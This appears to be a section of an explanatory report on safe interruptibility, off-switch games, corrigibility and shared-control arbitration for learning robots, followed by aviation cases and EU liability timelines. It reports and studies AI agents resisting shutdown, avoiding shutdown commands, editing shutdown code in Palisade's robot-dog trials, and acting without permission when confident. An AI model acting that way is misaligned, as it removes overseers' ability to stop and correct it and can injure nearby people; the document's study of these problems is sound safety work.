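Whether an algorithm meets this definition depends on how it values the next step. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of values Q(s, a) and move each entry towards a target:

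- **Q-learning:** r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)
- **Sarsa:** r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next

In the warehouse, "stop" is now one of the robot's actions outside. It is worth 0, while fetching the box is worth 1. Leaving discounting aside, the algorithms value a trip as follows:

| Algorithm | Next action used in the target | Value of going outside | What the robot learns |
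|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one, fetching the box | 1 | To go outside |
| Sarsa | The one it took, which is "stop" half the time | 0.5 | To stay indoors |
| Safe Sarsa | One drawn from its own policy, ignoring the interruption | Close to 1 | To go outside |

Orseau and Armstrong's repair, Safe Sarsa, changes only this term. How the software records a stop also matters. If it recorded the stop as an event in the environment, like the rain, Q-learning would value the trip at 0.5 too. HIL-SERL, the system that learns from takeovers on real robots, has a target similar to Safe Sarsa's, but it uses neural networks, which the proofs do not cover.

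### Why the proof needs stops that sometimes fail

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, with bounded rewards and suitably shrinking learning rates. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, while its exploration rate falls towards zero. If a stop always worked in some state, the agent could never try the alternatives there. The probability of compliance therefore has to stay below 1 and rise slowly. One suitable pair of schedules is

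ε(s) = c / √n(s) and θ(s) = 1 − c′ / √n(s)

where ε is the chance of a random action, n(s) is the number of visits to state s, and c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1.

With c′ = 1, the robot still ignores 1% of stop commands in a state it has visited 10,000 times. Reducing that rate to one in a million would take 10¹² visits. A smaller c′ makes failures rarer but slows exploration. An emergency stop beside a worker cannot be allowed to fail like this. A team could let stops fail only in a simulator and keep the real stop fully reliable, but the proof would then apply only to learning in the simulator.

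*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes an alternative without the schedule. During an interruption, the software feeds the agent simulated observations and rewards, so the agent's data look as if the task were continuing normally. This requires a simulation good enough to stand in for the real task.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of their result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, so great learning ability does not rule out safe interruptibility. But they leave open whether safe interruptibility extends to policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly. This gap matters because CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two of the algorithms for learning under a contact budget, are policy-search methods.

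A safely interruptible agent learns nothing from being stopped, which is its main drawback for preventing injuries. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is already correct. Suppose the supervisor keeps stopping the arm because it passes too close to the worker's face. If the reward takes no account of faces, the agent will keep choosing the same route.

### Stops as information about what people want

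Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) assumes that the robot does not have the right reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and updates it as it watches the person act. Both gain when the robot knows more, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot to learn.

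In one of their examples, the person makes two office supplies and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Making two paperclips earns the most at first (1.04), but the robot may infer a strong preference and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. Making one of each earns slightly less at first (1.00), but it can teach the robot that the person values both about equally, so that it makes 50 of each, worth 50.

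*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to being stopped. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person allow or stop it. Suppose the arm is considering a shortcut past the worker's forearm. The shortcut has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the worker and a 40% chance of being worth −20.

- **Act:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
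- **Switch off:** 0
- **Defer to a perfect judge:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring to the worker is best because the worker's decision depends on something the robot does not know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfect judge is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the action could turn out either good or bad.

If the worker makes the wrong decision at rate e in both cases, deferring is worth

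0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e

which falls below zero when e exceeds about 43%. A worker who decided by tossing a coin would bring the value down to −1. The robot has no reason to keep an off switch that works at random.

In this example, a robot that stops deferring switches itself off, which is usually harmless. The outcome changes when the robot is more confident that its action is good:

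| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which deferring stops paying | What the robot does above that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% | Acts without permission |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Acts without permission |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% | Acts without permission |

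An agent can sometimes reasonably refuse to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also model adults as making most of their mistakes when little is at stake, which strengthens the case for deferring to them. A person supervising a fast robot arm may instead make most of their mistakes when much is at stake, because the most dangerous movements leave the least time to decide.

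Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from, so designers cannot simply make it very uncertain. Asking also takes time. In the 99% row, deferring gains only 0.2 points, so the robot has no incentive to defer if the pause loses more than that.

### When the agent's model is wrong

The off-switch result assumes that the robot's uncertainty covers what the person really wants. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of what can happen when it doesn't. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the agent's reward function. In half of those cases, the agent calculates that an action is worth +54 when it is really worth −50. It ignores the command to shut down because it calculates a lower value for shutting down. These cases reduce the person's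 expected reward by 2.5 points. No other case is worth more than 2 points, so the person's expected reward is negative whatever instructions they give.

If the programmers hard-code the agent to obey a shutdown command, the person can earn 0.9 points on average, but the agent may avoid states in which it can receive the command. Carey considers giving the agent extra reward to compensate for being shut down. A large reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly. If the reward equals what it would otherwise have earned, trivial differences decide whether it shuts down, such as whether it loses or gains a fraction of a point by avoiding the button. He recommends a small, verified module that can override the agent, combined with a design that gives the agent no incentive to remove or bypass it. A hard-wired emergency stop provides the override but does not by itself ensure that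 the agent has no incentive to bypass it.

The robot's confidence can lead it to act without asking, even when there is no programming error. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that is 90% sure its user would like a hotel. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, compared with 40.5 for asking a perfectly reliable user. If the user's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking. It could also ask and then ignore the answer. Neth's broader objection is that designers now have to give the robot the right initial probabilities, which may be as hard as giving it the right reward.

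### What obedience costs

Following every order can lead to worse results when people make mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants. With a correct model, the second robot does at least as well on average. It does better if the person sometimes gives poor orders, but it has to disobey some orders to do so.

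The advantage can disappear when the robot's model is wrong. In their simulations, robots whose models left out features that mattered to the person disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features made robots more obedient and did much less harm. A robot arm whose model includes speed but not distance from the worker's face might overrule the worker for no good reason.

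Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey every order for an initial period, such as the first ten orders. During this period, it checks whether its model would have led it to follow a first order from the person. If the model often would not have, the robot keeps obeying. Carey replies that some errors would pass this test. If the software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, its predictions can look perfect even though it always carries out the bad one.

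Obeying a mistaken stop at the bench usually only delays a handover, so there is little to gain from letting the arm overrule stops. Disobeying an order to move is easier to justify, because a mistaken one could injure somebody. Stops need more care when stopping is itself dangerous, as with a robot that might fall over.

### When the robot can see more than the person

Deferring to a person can be a poor choice even if that person reasons perfectly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a software assistant with code that deletes files. Only the user knows the operating system's version, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. The four combinations of system version and code version are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

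| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | +3 | −5 |
| **New system** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the user should allow the code only on the new system, for an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and defers only on new code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Under the best joint strategy, the assistant therefore bypasses the user half the time.

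If the assistant told the user which code it had, the user could allow only the two matching combinations, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Always deferring would then be best. Garber and colleagues prove that a robot can always defer if it can communicate everything it has observed, but that communicating only part of it sometimes makes deferring less attractive. Giving the person more information can also make deferring less attractive. A robot arm that asks for permission should therefore also report what its sensors show, such as a part slipping in the gripper, although a worker may not have time to take it all in.

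### Designs that do not rely on uncertainty

Other researchers define what a controllable agent must do without requiring it to be uncertain about people's preferences. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set three conditions:

- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down whenever the person requests it.
- **Vigilance:** the person requests it whenever continuing would be worse than shutting down, given what they know.
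- **Caution:** shutting down does no harm on average.

"Human Control: Definitions and Algorithms" proves that an agent will not leave a person worse off on average if it stops when told to (obedience), ensures that the person tells it to stop whenever continuing would be harmful (vigilance), and can be stopped without harm (caution). A robot arm holding a heavy part above a worker's foot could fail the caution condition if stopping made it drop the part. Vigilance is harder to ensure, since supervisors get tired and cannot see everything.

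Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that agents meeting some apparently harmless conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. His proposed solution, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Suppose an agent earns 3 points in a short run, which ends with a shutdown, and 8 in a long one, and the two are equally likely. By giving up 1 point to obstruct the button, it could raise the chance of a long run to 90%. An ordinary agent would do so, because its expected score would rise from 5.5 to 6.5. Thornley's agent would leave the button alone, because obstructing it would leave the agent with 2 points instead of 3 in a short run and 7 instead of 8 in a long one.

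*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent several separate reward functions, including one that protects the off switch. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts shutdown, whereas the off-switch game requires an agent that already aims to serve the person. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that technical solutions to the problem can greatly reduce performance. Whether the benefits justify the lost performance depends partly on how strongly real systems resist being stopped.

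### What physical tests have yet to show

The main results on safe interruptibility and the off-switch game are mathematical, and Milli and colleagues' experiments were simulations, so none of them tested a physical robot learning beside people. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. These trials show that resistance can occur on a physical machine, but not that interruptions during training caused it. The model could edit the shutdown code, which an arm that outputs only motor commands cannot do.

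A more direct test would train two identical arms on the same handover task, with two routes to the worker's palm, one better than the other. A supervisor would stop one arm on half its trips along the better route, for reasons unrelated to its performance, and never stop the other. The team would then end the interruptions and count how often each arm chose that route. If the interrupted arm used it less, it would have learned to avoid being stopped. Repeating the test with part of the bench hidden from the supervisor would show whether the arm had also learned to move where nobody was watching.

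## Deciding between the human's action and the machine's

A stop is the simplest command a worker can give a robot arm. Often, though, the worker wants the arm to keep moving, but differently. If they push a joystick to the left while the agent steers to the right, the motors can carry out only one movement. Engineers call the rule that settles this arbitration:

u = f(u_h, u_r, x)

Here u_h is the person's command, u_r is the robot's command, x is the current state, and u is the command that reaches the motors. Systems that divide control between an operator and a machine in this way are usually called *shared autonomy* systems, as *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) explains.

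### Why the commands differ

The worker and the agent may have different information. The worker may see a crack that the camera misses, or a force sensor may detect that the part is slipping before the worker notices. They may also have different goals, such as when the worker wants the part in the left tray but the agent has learned to use the right one. Or one of them may be wrong, for example if the worker bumped the joystick or the network mistook a glove for a part.

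The right response depends on why the person and the machine disagree. If one side knows more, its command should usually prevail. If their goals differ, the person should normally decide, because the arm is there to do the person's work. If either side has made an error, the system should block the mistaken command before it reaches the motors.

But the software often has only the two commands to decide from. A joystick pushed to the left sends the same signal whether the worker has noticed a crack, prefers the left tray or has bumped the stick. Every arbitration rule therefore contains an assumption, often unstated, about why people and machines disagree.

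### Giving one side priority

The simplest rule always gives priority to the same side, either the human or the machine. In one version, tested in *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), any joystick movement above a tiny threshold gives the operator full control of a robot arm. When the operator lets go, the robot carries on by itself.

Giving the person priority is an easy rule to understand, but it means the machine also carries out the person's mistakes. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) describes a driver who looks up from a phone, wrongly believes that the self-driving car is about to crash, and jerks the wheel. If the driver has priority, the car swerves.

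The opposite rule gives the machine priority when it detects danger. *HI-DWA* (2022), a paper on remotely steered robots, describes this as using the autonomous controller as a safeguard. The person normally has full control, but the robot takes over to prevent a collision.

A safeguard would block the startled driver's swerve, but it can override a person who has information the robot lacks. In another of Trautman's examples, a crowd stands between a robot and a service lift. The operator hears that the crowd's own lift is arriving and steers the robot straight ahead, because the way is about to clear. The safeguard detects only people in the way, so it overrides the operator and sends the robot towards the wall, where the moving crowd traps it. Both examples are thought experiments, but they show why neither fixed order is right for every conflict.

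Even when the person has priority, taking over has a cost and may not happen in time. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, calculate when it is worthwhile. Let Δ be the future cost that the team would save if the person had control, h the effort of taking over, and p the probability that an attempted takeover succeeds when the machine has not asked for one. An unprompted takeover pays if

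p · Δ ≥ h

Suppose Δ is 10 points and h is 2. The takeover is worthwhile if p is at least 20%. A tired supervisor with a p of 10% would gain 1 point on average and lose 2. Asking for help uses up 1 point but makes the takeover certain in the model, so the team gains 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 points. Asking is therefore better than waiting for the person to step in unless p is above 90%.

The model therefore supports early requests for help, especially when supervisors are inattentive. Banik and Hovakimyan tested it on the altitude control of a four-rotor drone, but they have not calibrated p on real operators. A real supervisor may also respond to a request too late or not at all.

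### Why averaging can cause a collision

Weighted blending avoids choosing a side by averaging the commands. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, writes the rule as

u = K_h · u_h + K_R · u_R, with K_h + K_R = 1

where K_h and K_R are the weights of the person and the robot. Blending is quick to compute and works well when the commands differ only slightly. The robot can, for example, smooth out a trembling hand.

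Averaging the human's and the agent's actions can fail when there are two good ways round an obstacle. Suppose a crate stands in the arm's path. The worker steers the arm to pass 0.5 m to the left of the crate's centre, and the agent steers it to pass 0.5 m to the right. Both routes are safe, but with equal weights the arm drives straight into the crate. If the arm has to stay at least 0.2 m from the centre to clear the crate, it hits the crate whenever the agent's weight is between 30% and 70%.

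This also happens in simulation. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) describes a program that searches for situations in which shared control goes wrong. It found collisions even when the simulated person was nearly perfect, because the person's input and the machine's sometimes pointed to opposite sides of an obstacle. Checking each input separately would not have prevented these collisions. The software has to check the blended command, and *HI-DWA* notes that many blending systems do not.

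Trautman proposes comparing whole routes instead of averaging commands. The software estimates how likely the person and the robot are to take each route, multiplies these probabilities by a score for how well the two routes agree, and picks the pair with the highest product. Suppose the worker's joystick signal is noisy, so the software estimates only an 80% chance that they want to go left. The robot's planner gives the right-hand route a probability of 60%. Routes on the same side have an agreement score of 1, and routes on opposite sides have a score of 0.1.

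| Worker's route | Robot's route | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.8 × 0.4 × 1 | 0.32 |
| Right | Right | 0.2 × 0.6 × 1 | 0.12 |
| Left | Right | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.048 |
| Right | Left | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.008 |

The arm goes left, although the robot's planner rated the right slightly higher. The method rules out the path through the crate because neither side gives it any probability. Trautman proves that the method makes the best trade-off between safety, efficiency and agreement with the operator, but the proof relies on the model's probabilities. If the planner has not detected the crate, the method can still choose a path through it.

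Zhou and colleagues compared simpler rules with real operators. Their robot used a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They tested full takeover, equal blending and a blend that gave the robot a weight of

1 / (1 + exp(−6 · cos θ))

where θ is the angle between the two commands. When the commands point the same way, the robot has 99.8% of the control. At a right angle, each side has half, and when the commands are opposite, the person has 99.8%.

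| Rule | Success in simulation (14 people) | Success on a real arm (13 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Blending by agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Person takes over | 65.5% | 77.4% |

In simulation, equal blending was no more successful than the person alone and did not reduce their workload. Zhou and colleagues think this is because one task needed a long movement in the opposite direction to the robot's. Two equal and opposite commands cancel out, so the arm hardly moves.

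The study does not show which rule is best in general. The significance tests for success compared each rule with the person or the robot working alone, not with the other rules. The robot also failed more than 90% of the time by itself, which favours rules that let the person overrule it. Nobody worked within the arm's reach, so the results measure success at tasks such as stacking cups, not injuries.

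### Working out what the person wants

If the conflict is about goals, the robot can try to infer the person's goal and help them reach it. Many systems don't help until they are confident about one goal. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues argue in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) that a robot can help much earlier, because some movements are useful for several goals at once.

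Their software keeps a probability for each possible goal g and updates it after every joystick input, much as the noisily rational model does when it forecasts where a person will move. It then chooses the action a with the lowest expected remaining cost:

minimise Σ_g P(g) · Q_g(x, u_h, a)

Q_g is the cost of reaching goal g after the person's input and the robot's action. Suppose two trays stand ahead of the arm, one to the left and one to the right. If the arm moves forward, it needs 5 more seconds to reach either tray. If it moves left, it needs 4 more seconds to reach the left tray or 8 to reach the right. If each tray is equally likely to be the goal, moving forward leaves 5 seconds on average and moving left leaves 6, so the arm moves forward. It moves left only when the probability that the left tray is the goal exceeds 75%.

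The software counts only the person's inputs as evidence. If it also counted movements the robot added, it would assign a higher and higher probability to its first guess.

Javdani and colleagues compared this method with a blending method that waited for a confident prediction. In the first study, ten people with experience in robotics picked up objects with a robot arm. They were faster with the new method and used the joystick less, but felt less in control. They tended to prefer blending, though not by a statistically significant margin. One participant disliked the feeling that the arm had "a mind of its own".

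In the second study, participants had the harder task of positioning a fork above a piece of food. The blending method had low confidence in its prediction of the goal for most of the task and helped only 31% of the time. Participants succeeded more often and worked faster with the new method than with blending, and they preferred it, although they felt less in control. Full autonomy was even faster, but the robot chose the food itself, and one participant complained that it had ignored the marshmallow they wanted.

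In the feeding study, when the camera had located the food slightly wrongly, the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the person tried to correct it. The software treated the disagreement as uncertainty about the goal, but the cause was a measurement error. Resisting a person's corrections near their face could injure them. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the robot should detect the problem and reduce its help.

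In a third study, participants tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped them. With the new method, the robot continually updated its prediction of which box the person would choose next and switched to another box if necessary. Participants' hands spent significantly less time within 8 cm of the robot's hand, a distance Javdani and colleagues counted as a collision. The robot therefore got in people's way less, but the smallest distance in each trial did not differ between methods, so the study doesn't show that the closest encounters became safer.

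### Choosing a good action close to the person's

Goal inference needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes an agent, called the copilot, that needs neither. The copilot receives the person's command as part of its observation and learns the value Q of each action by trial and error. Some of its reward is programmed, such as a penalty for tilting too far, and the rest depends on whether the person achieved their goal.

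The copilot does not simply take the action with the highest value, because people steer badly when their commands seem to have no effect. Instead, it discards poor actions and picks the remaining one closest to the person's. If Q′ is an action's value minus the value of the worst action, an action remains available if

Q′(a) ≥ (1 − α) · Q′(best action)

The setting α controls how much the copilot tolerates. Suppose the worker commands a hard left turn:

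| Action | Q′ | Available at α = 0.2 | Available at α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle right | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Straight ahead | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Gentle left | 7 | No | Yes |
| Hard left | 0 | No | No |

At α = 0 the arm always takes the best action, and at α = 1 it always takes the human's action. With α = 0.2 it goes straight ahead, and with α = 0.4 it turns gently left.

Twelve people tried the method in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player has to land a spacecraft between two flags. Only the player could see the flags. Every participant landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the copilot than alone. Compared with the copilot alone, the teams succeeded more often but also crashed more often. However, a low crash rate is of little use if the spacecraft rarely lands in the right place. In the simulated tests, the copilot alone crashed in only 16% of attempts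 but landed in the right place in only 3%.

Reddy and colleagues found the same pattern when four people landed a real quadrotor and pointed its camera at a chosen object. The test provides little evidence about choosing a nearby good action, because α was 1 whenever the person pressed a key and 0 otherwise. The person therefore had full control while steering, and the copilot flew the rest of the time.

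The rule also doesn't guarantee safety. The values combine progress on the task with danger, so a risky shortcut can count as a good action if it saves enough time. A robot arm that uses this rule near people would still need a separate check on the final command.

### Changing a command only as far as safety requires

Some systems leave the task to the person and restrict only dangerous commands. A common version waits until the last possible moment, then replaces the person's command with the safest one available. The person keeps their freedom for as long as possible, but the change can be abrupt. Researchers call the result *automation surprise*, where a machine does something its operator did not expect and may not understand.

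A team from Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute designed a gentler filter. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, describe it as a human-centred safety filter and tested it in a realistic car-racing simulator. Thirty times a second, it solves this problem:

minimise ‖u_human − u‖² subject to Q(x, u) ≥ γ · V(x)

V(x) is again the smallest margin the car will have if it drives as safely as possible, and Q(x, u) is the smallest margin if it first carries out command u and then drives as safely as possible. The setting γ limits how quickly the margin may shrink, as in a control barrier function, and was 0.7 in the study.

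If the margin to the edge of the track is 2 m, the next command has to leave at least 1.4 m. Suppose the driver's command would leave 1 m and the safest command 2 m. If the margin changes evenly between them, the filter moves the driver's command 40% of the way towards the safest one.

The filter's output lies between two commands, as in weighted blending, but the filter tests 2,000 mixtures and only uses a mixture that satisfies the safety condition. If the driver's own command satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

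Q and V are estimates from a neural network that trained for more than three weeks. Because the estimates can be wrong, there is no proof that the filter is safe, and the evidence for it is mainly experimental. The network's errors led to unsatisfactory safety results when Oh and colleagues let the filter search all possible commands, so they limited the search to mixtures with the safest command.

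### The study of 83 drivers

Oh and colleagues divided 83 people into three groups with similar driving experience. The new filter assisted 29 people, a last-moment filter assisted 29, and 25 had no assistance. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes under their group's condition, and five minutes without help. Before the middle session, the researchers told all participants only that they might receive assistance.

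The new filter intervened more often than the last-moment filter (30.3% of the time, against 19.7%) but changed the driver's commands less. The average change was 0.184, against 0.305, on a scale where steering, throttle and brake each run from −1 to 1. The table compares the new filter with the other two conditions.

| Measure | Compared with no filter | Compared with the last-moment filter |
|---|---|---|
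| Leaving the track | Significantly less often | No significant difference |
| Collisions | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| All failures | Significantly fewer | No significant difference |
| Sense of control | No significant difference | Significantly stronger |
| Satisfaction | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |

Both filters used the same network to judge danger, so the differences in how people felt probably come from how the filters intervened. Small, early corrections seem to bother people less than rare, large ones.

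Collisions were less frequent with the new filter, but the difference could be due to chance. Oh and colleagues suggest two reasons why the difference was not clearer. They did not train the filter against opponents who were trying to cause a crash, because that would have made overtaking impossible. Drivers without a filter also often left the track while overtaking, before they could hit anyone. This is the most important gap in the results for a robot arm beside a worker, because avoiding a moving worker is more like avoiding another car than staying on the track.

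Drivers without a filter reported the strongest sense of control on average. Oh and colleagues conclude that their filter does not compromise it, but a non-significant difference between groups of 29 and 25 cannot rule out a reduction.

The third session tested for over-reliance, in which people come to depend on assistance and perform worse without it. The unassisted group's average lap times kept improving. Both filter groups became slower once the filter was off, and ended up slightly slower than the unassisted group. None of these differences was significant, so they are only weak evidence of over-reliance. A worker used to a filter might take similar risks at a bench without one, but a racing-game experiment can't show how likely that is.

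### When pilots received conflicting commands

Aviation provides much better evidence of what happens when people and automatic systems disagree with lives at stake. The systems in the following two cases were fixed programs that did not use reinforcement learning, but a learning robot would raise the same problems of deciding whose action to follow.

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet approached each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's collision avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, and the Boeing's issued an instruction to descend. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, while the Boeing's crew followed their system. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

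In its 2004 report, Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation found that the controller had noticed the danger too late and that the Tupolev's crew had acted against the system's command. It also found that the rules for using the system were incomplete and partly contradictory. The controller did not know what instructions the system had given either crew. Following either the controller or the system could have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had done the same, but they collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed the system.

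International rules now require pilots to follow the avoidance system even if a controller says the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Giving the machine priority makes sense here because the systems on the two aircraft coordinate their commands and there is no time for discussion, but it works only if every crew knows the rule in advance.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of giving a machine too much power. A program called MCAS lowered the aircraft's nose when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the sensor's reading was about 21 degrees too high. The captain pressed a switch to raise the nose, but MCAS could start again five seconds after he released it. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in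 March 2019 after another false reading, killing 157.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee reported in 2019 that the pilots' manuals and training did not mention MCAS, which relied on a single sensor. The committee also found faults in maintenance and in how the crew worked together. In this severe case of automation surprise, the pilots could have switched off the motor that MCAS controlled, but first they had to recognise the problem among several other warnings.

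The pilots nominally had priority, because pressing the switch interrupted MCAS. But each correction had only a temporary effect, and the program had no rule for treating repeated corrections, even more than 20, as evidence that its information might be wrong. The US Federal Aviation Administration required changes to this design before it let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and can never move the nose further than the pilots can counteract with the control column.

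A designer of a learning robot could apply the same limits. If a worker pushes the arm away and has to push it again when it returns, the second push should count as strong evidence that something is wrong. The arm should then stop and wait for the worker to restart it.

### People outside the vehicle

Some of the people a machine endangers have no control over it. On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 in California, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the traffic behind them.

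On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Potter notes that Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market, although the order covers only California. Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) reports that Waymo had offered these rides in five of its 13 operating areas.

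None of these reports traces the behaviour to a particular training method, so the case is not evidence about reinforcement learning. It does show a gap in the usual idea of arbitration. The construction crew and the police had better information about the road than the cars had, and the police also had the authority to stop the cars. But they had no direct control, such as a joystick. They gave commands through cones, signs and flashing lights, which could affect a car only if its software recognised them as instructions.

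If a colleague walking past the assembly bench raises a hand to stop the arm, the gesture will also have no effect under a rule that combines only the worker's joystick input and the agent's command. Anyone the arm could injure needs a way to stop it, such as an emergency button within reach of its path. For people who don't know about the button, a filter that detects them and keeps the arm away is more reliable.

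### Which rule suits which conflict

Priority should normally go to the human or machine with better information about the decision. The worker knows which tray they want and whether a part looks damaged. The robot usually has more precise data on its own speed and braking distance. One system can therefore use different rules for different decisions, with the worker choosing the tray and the filter limiting how fast the arm moves to it.

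When time is short, someone has to set the priorities in advance. The crews at Überlingen had about half a minute and still could not resolve two contradictory commands. At the bench, the arm may be a few tenths of a second from hitting the worker, which is too little time to ask what the worker wants. If there are several seconds to spare and it is unclear which tray the worker means, asking does little harm.

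Who bears the risk also matters. A person may reasonably accept some risk to their own hand for a faster handover, as far as the employer and the safety rules allow, but they should not be able to accept that risk for a colleague. A joystick command that brings the arm close to someone else therefore needs a stricter check than one that affects only the operator.

The machine can experiment more freely with decisions that can be reversed. If the arm puts a part in the wrong tray, the worker can move it, so the machine does little harm if it infers the worker's goal and is occasionally wrong. When a mistake could cause harm that can't be undone, such as a crushed finger, the system should follow the more cautious command, whether it comes from the worker or the machine. This assumes that the cautious command really is safer, as a stop usually is.

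| Rule | Where it suits | Where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Person has priority | The person understands the situation and has time to act | A startled or distracted person can cause immediate harm |
| Machine has priority | Danger is seconds away and the sensors are reliable | A sensor fault can repeatedly overrule a correct person |
| Weighted blending | Both commands follow nearly the same path | The commands pass an obstacle on opposite sides |
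| Inferring the goal | The possible goals are known and mistakes are easy to undo | The robot misjudges a position close to somebody's body |
| Good action nearest the person's | The goal is hard to describe but success is easy to recognise | Task rewards can outweigh a rare injury |
| Smallest safe change | The person can do the task but may overlook a hazard | The estimate of what is safe is wrong |

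For the arm at the bench, a sensible order would put stop commands first, which the arm obeys from anyone unless stopping is itself hazardous. A verified filter would then check every other command, including the worker's. Within the filter's limits, the worker's joystick would overrule the agent, and the agent could infer the worker's goal when the joystick is idle. If the filter blocks the worker, the arm should show why, for example by lighting up the side where it detected a hand. The worker can then look for a danger they missed or report that the sensor is wrong.

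## Legal duties and liability

The European Union (EU) will soon legally require several design rules from the earlier sections, such as giving stop commands priority and keeping a learning system within fixed limits. As of early December 2026, most of the EU's new rules for learning robots do not apply yet. The United States has no comparable federal rules and relies mainly on employers' general duty to keep workplaces safe and on lawsuits after an injury.

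### Which rules apply in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, sets specific requirements for machines that learn. It applies from 20 January 2027, under a correction listed by IBF Solutions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. The EU has rewritten its rules on compensation for people harmed by defective products. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, the new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

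| Law | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Machinery Directive (2006) | In force until 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation (2023) | Main requirements apply from 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act (2024), high-risk systems | Main requirements apply from 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Old Product Liability Directive (1985) | Covers products that reach the market up to 8 December 2026 |
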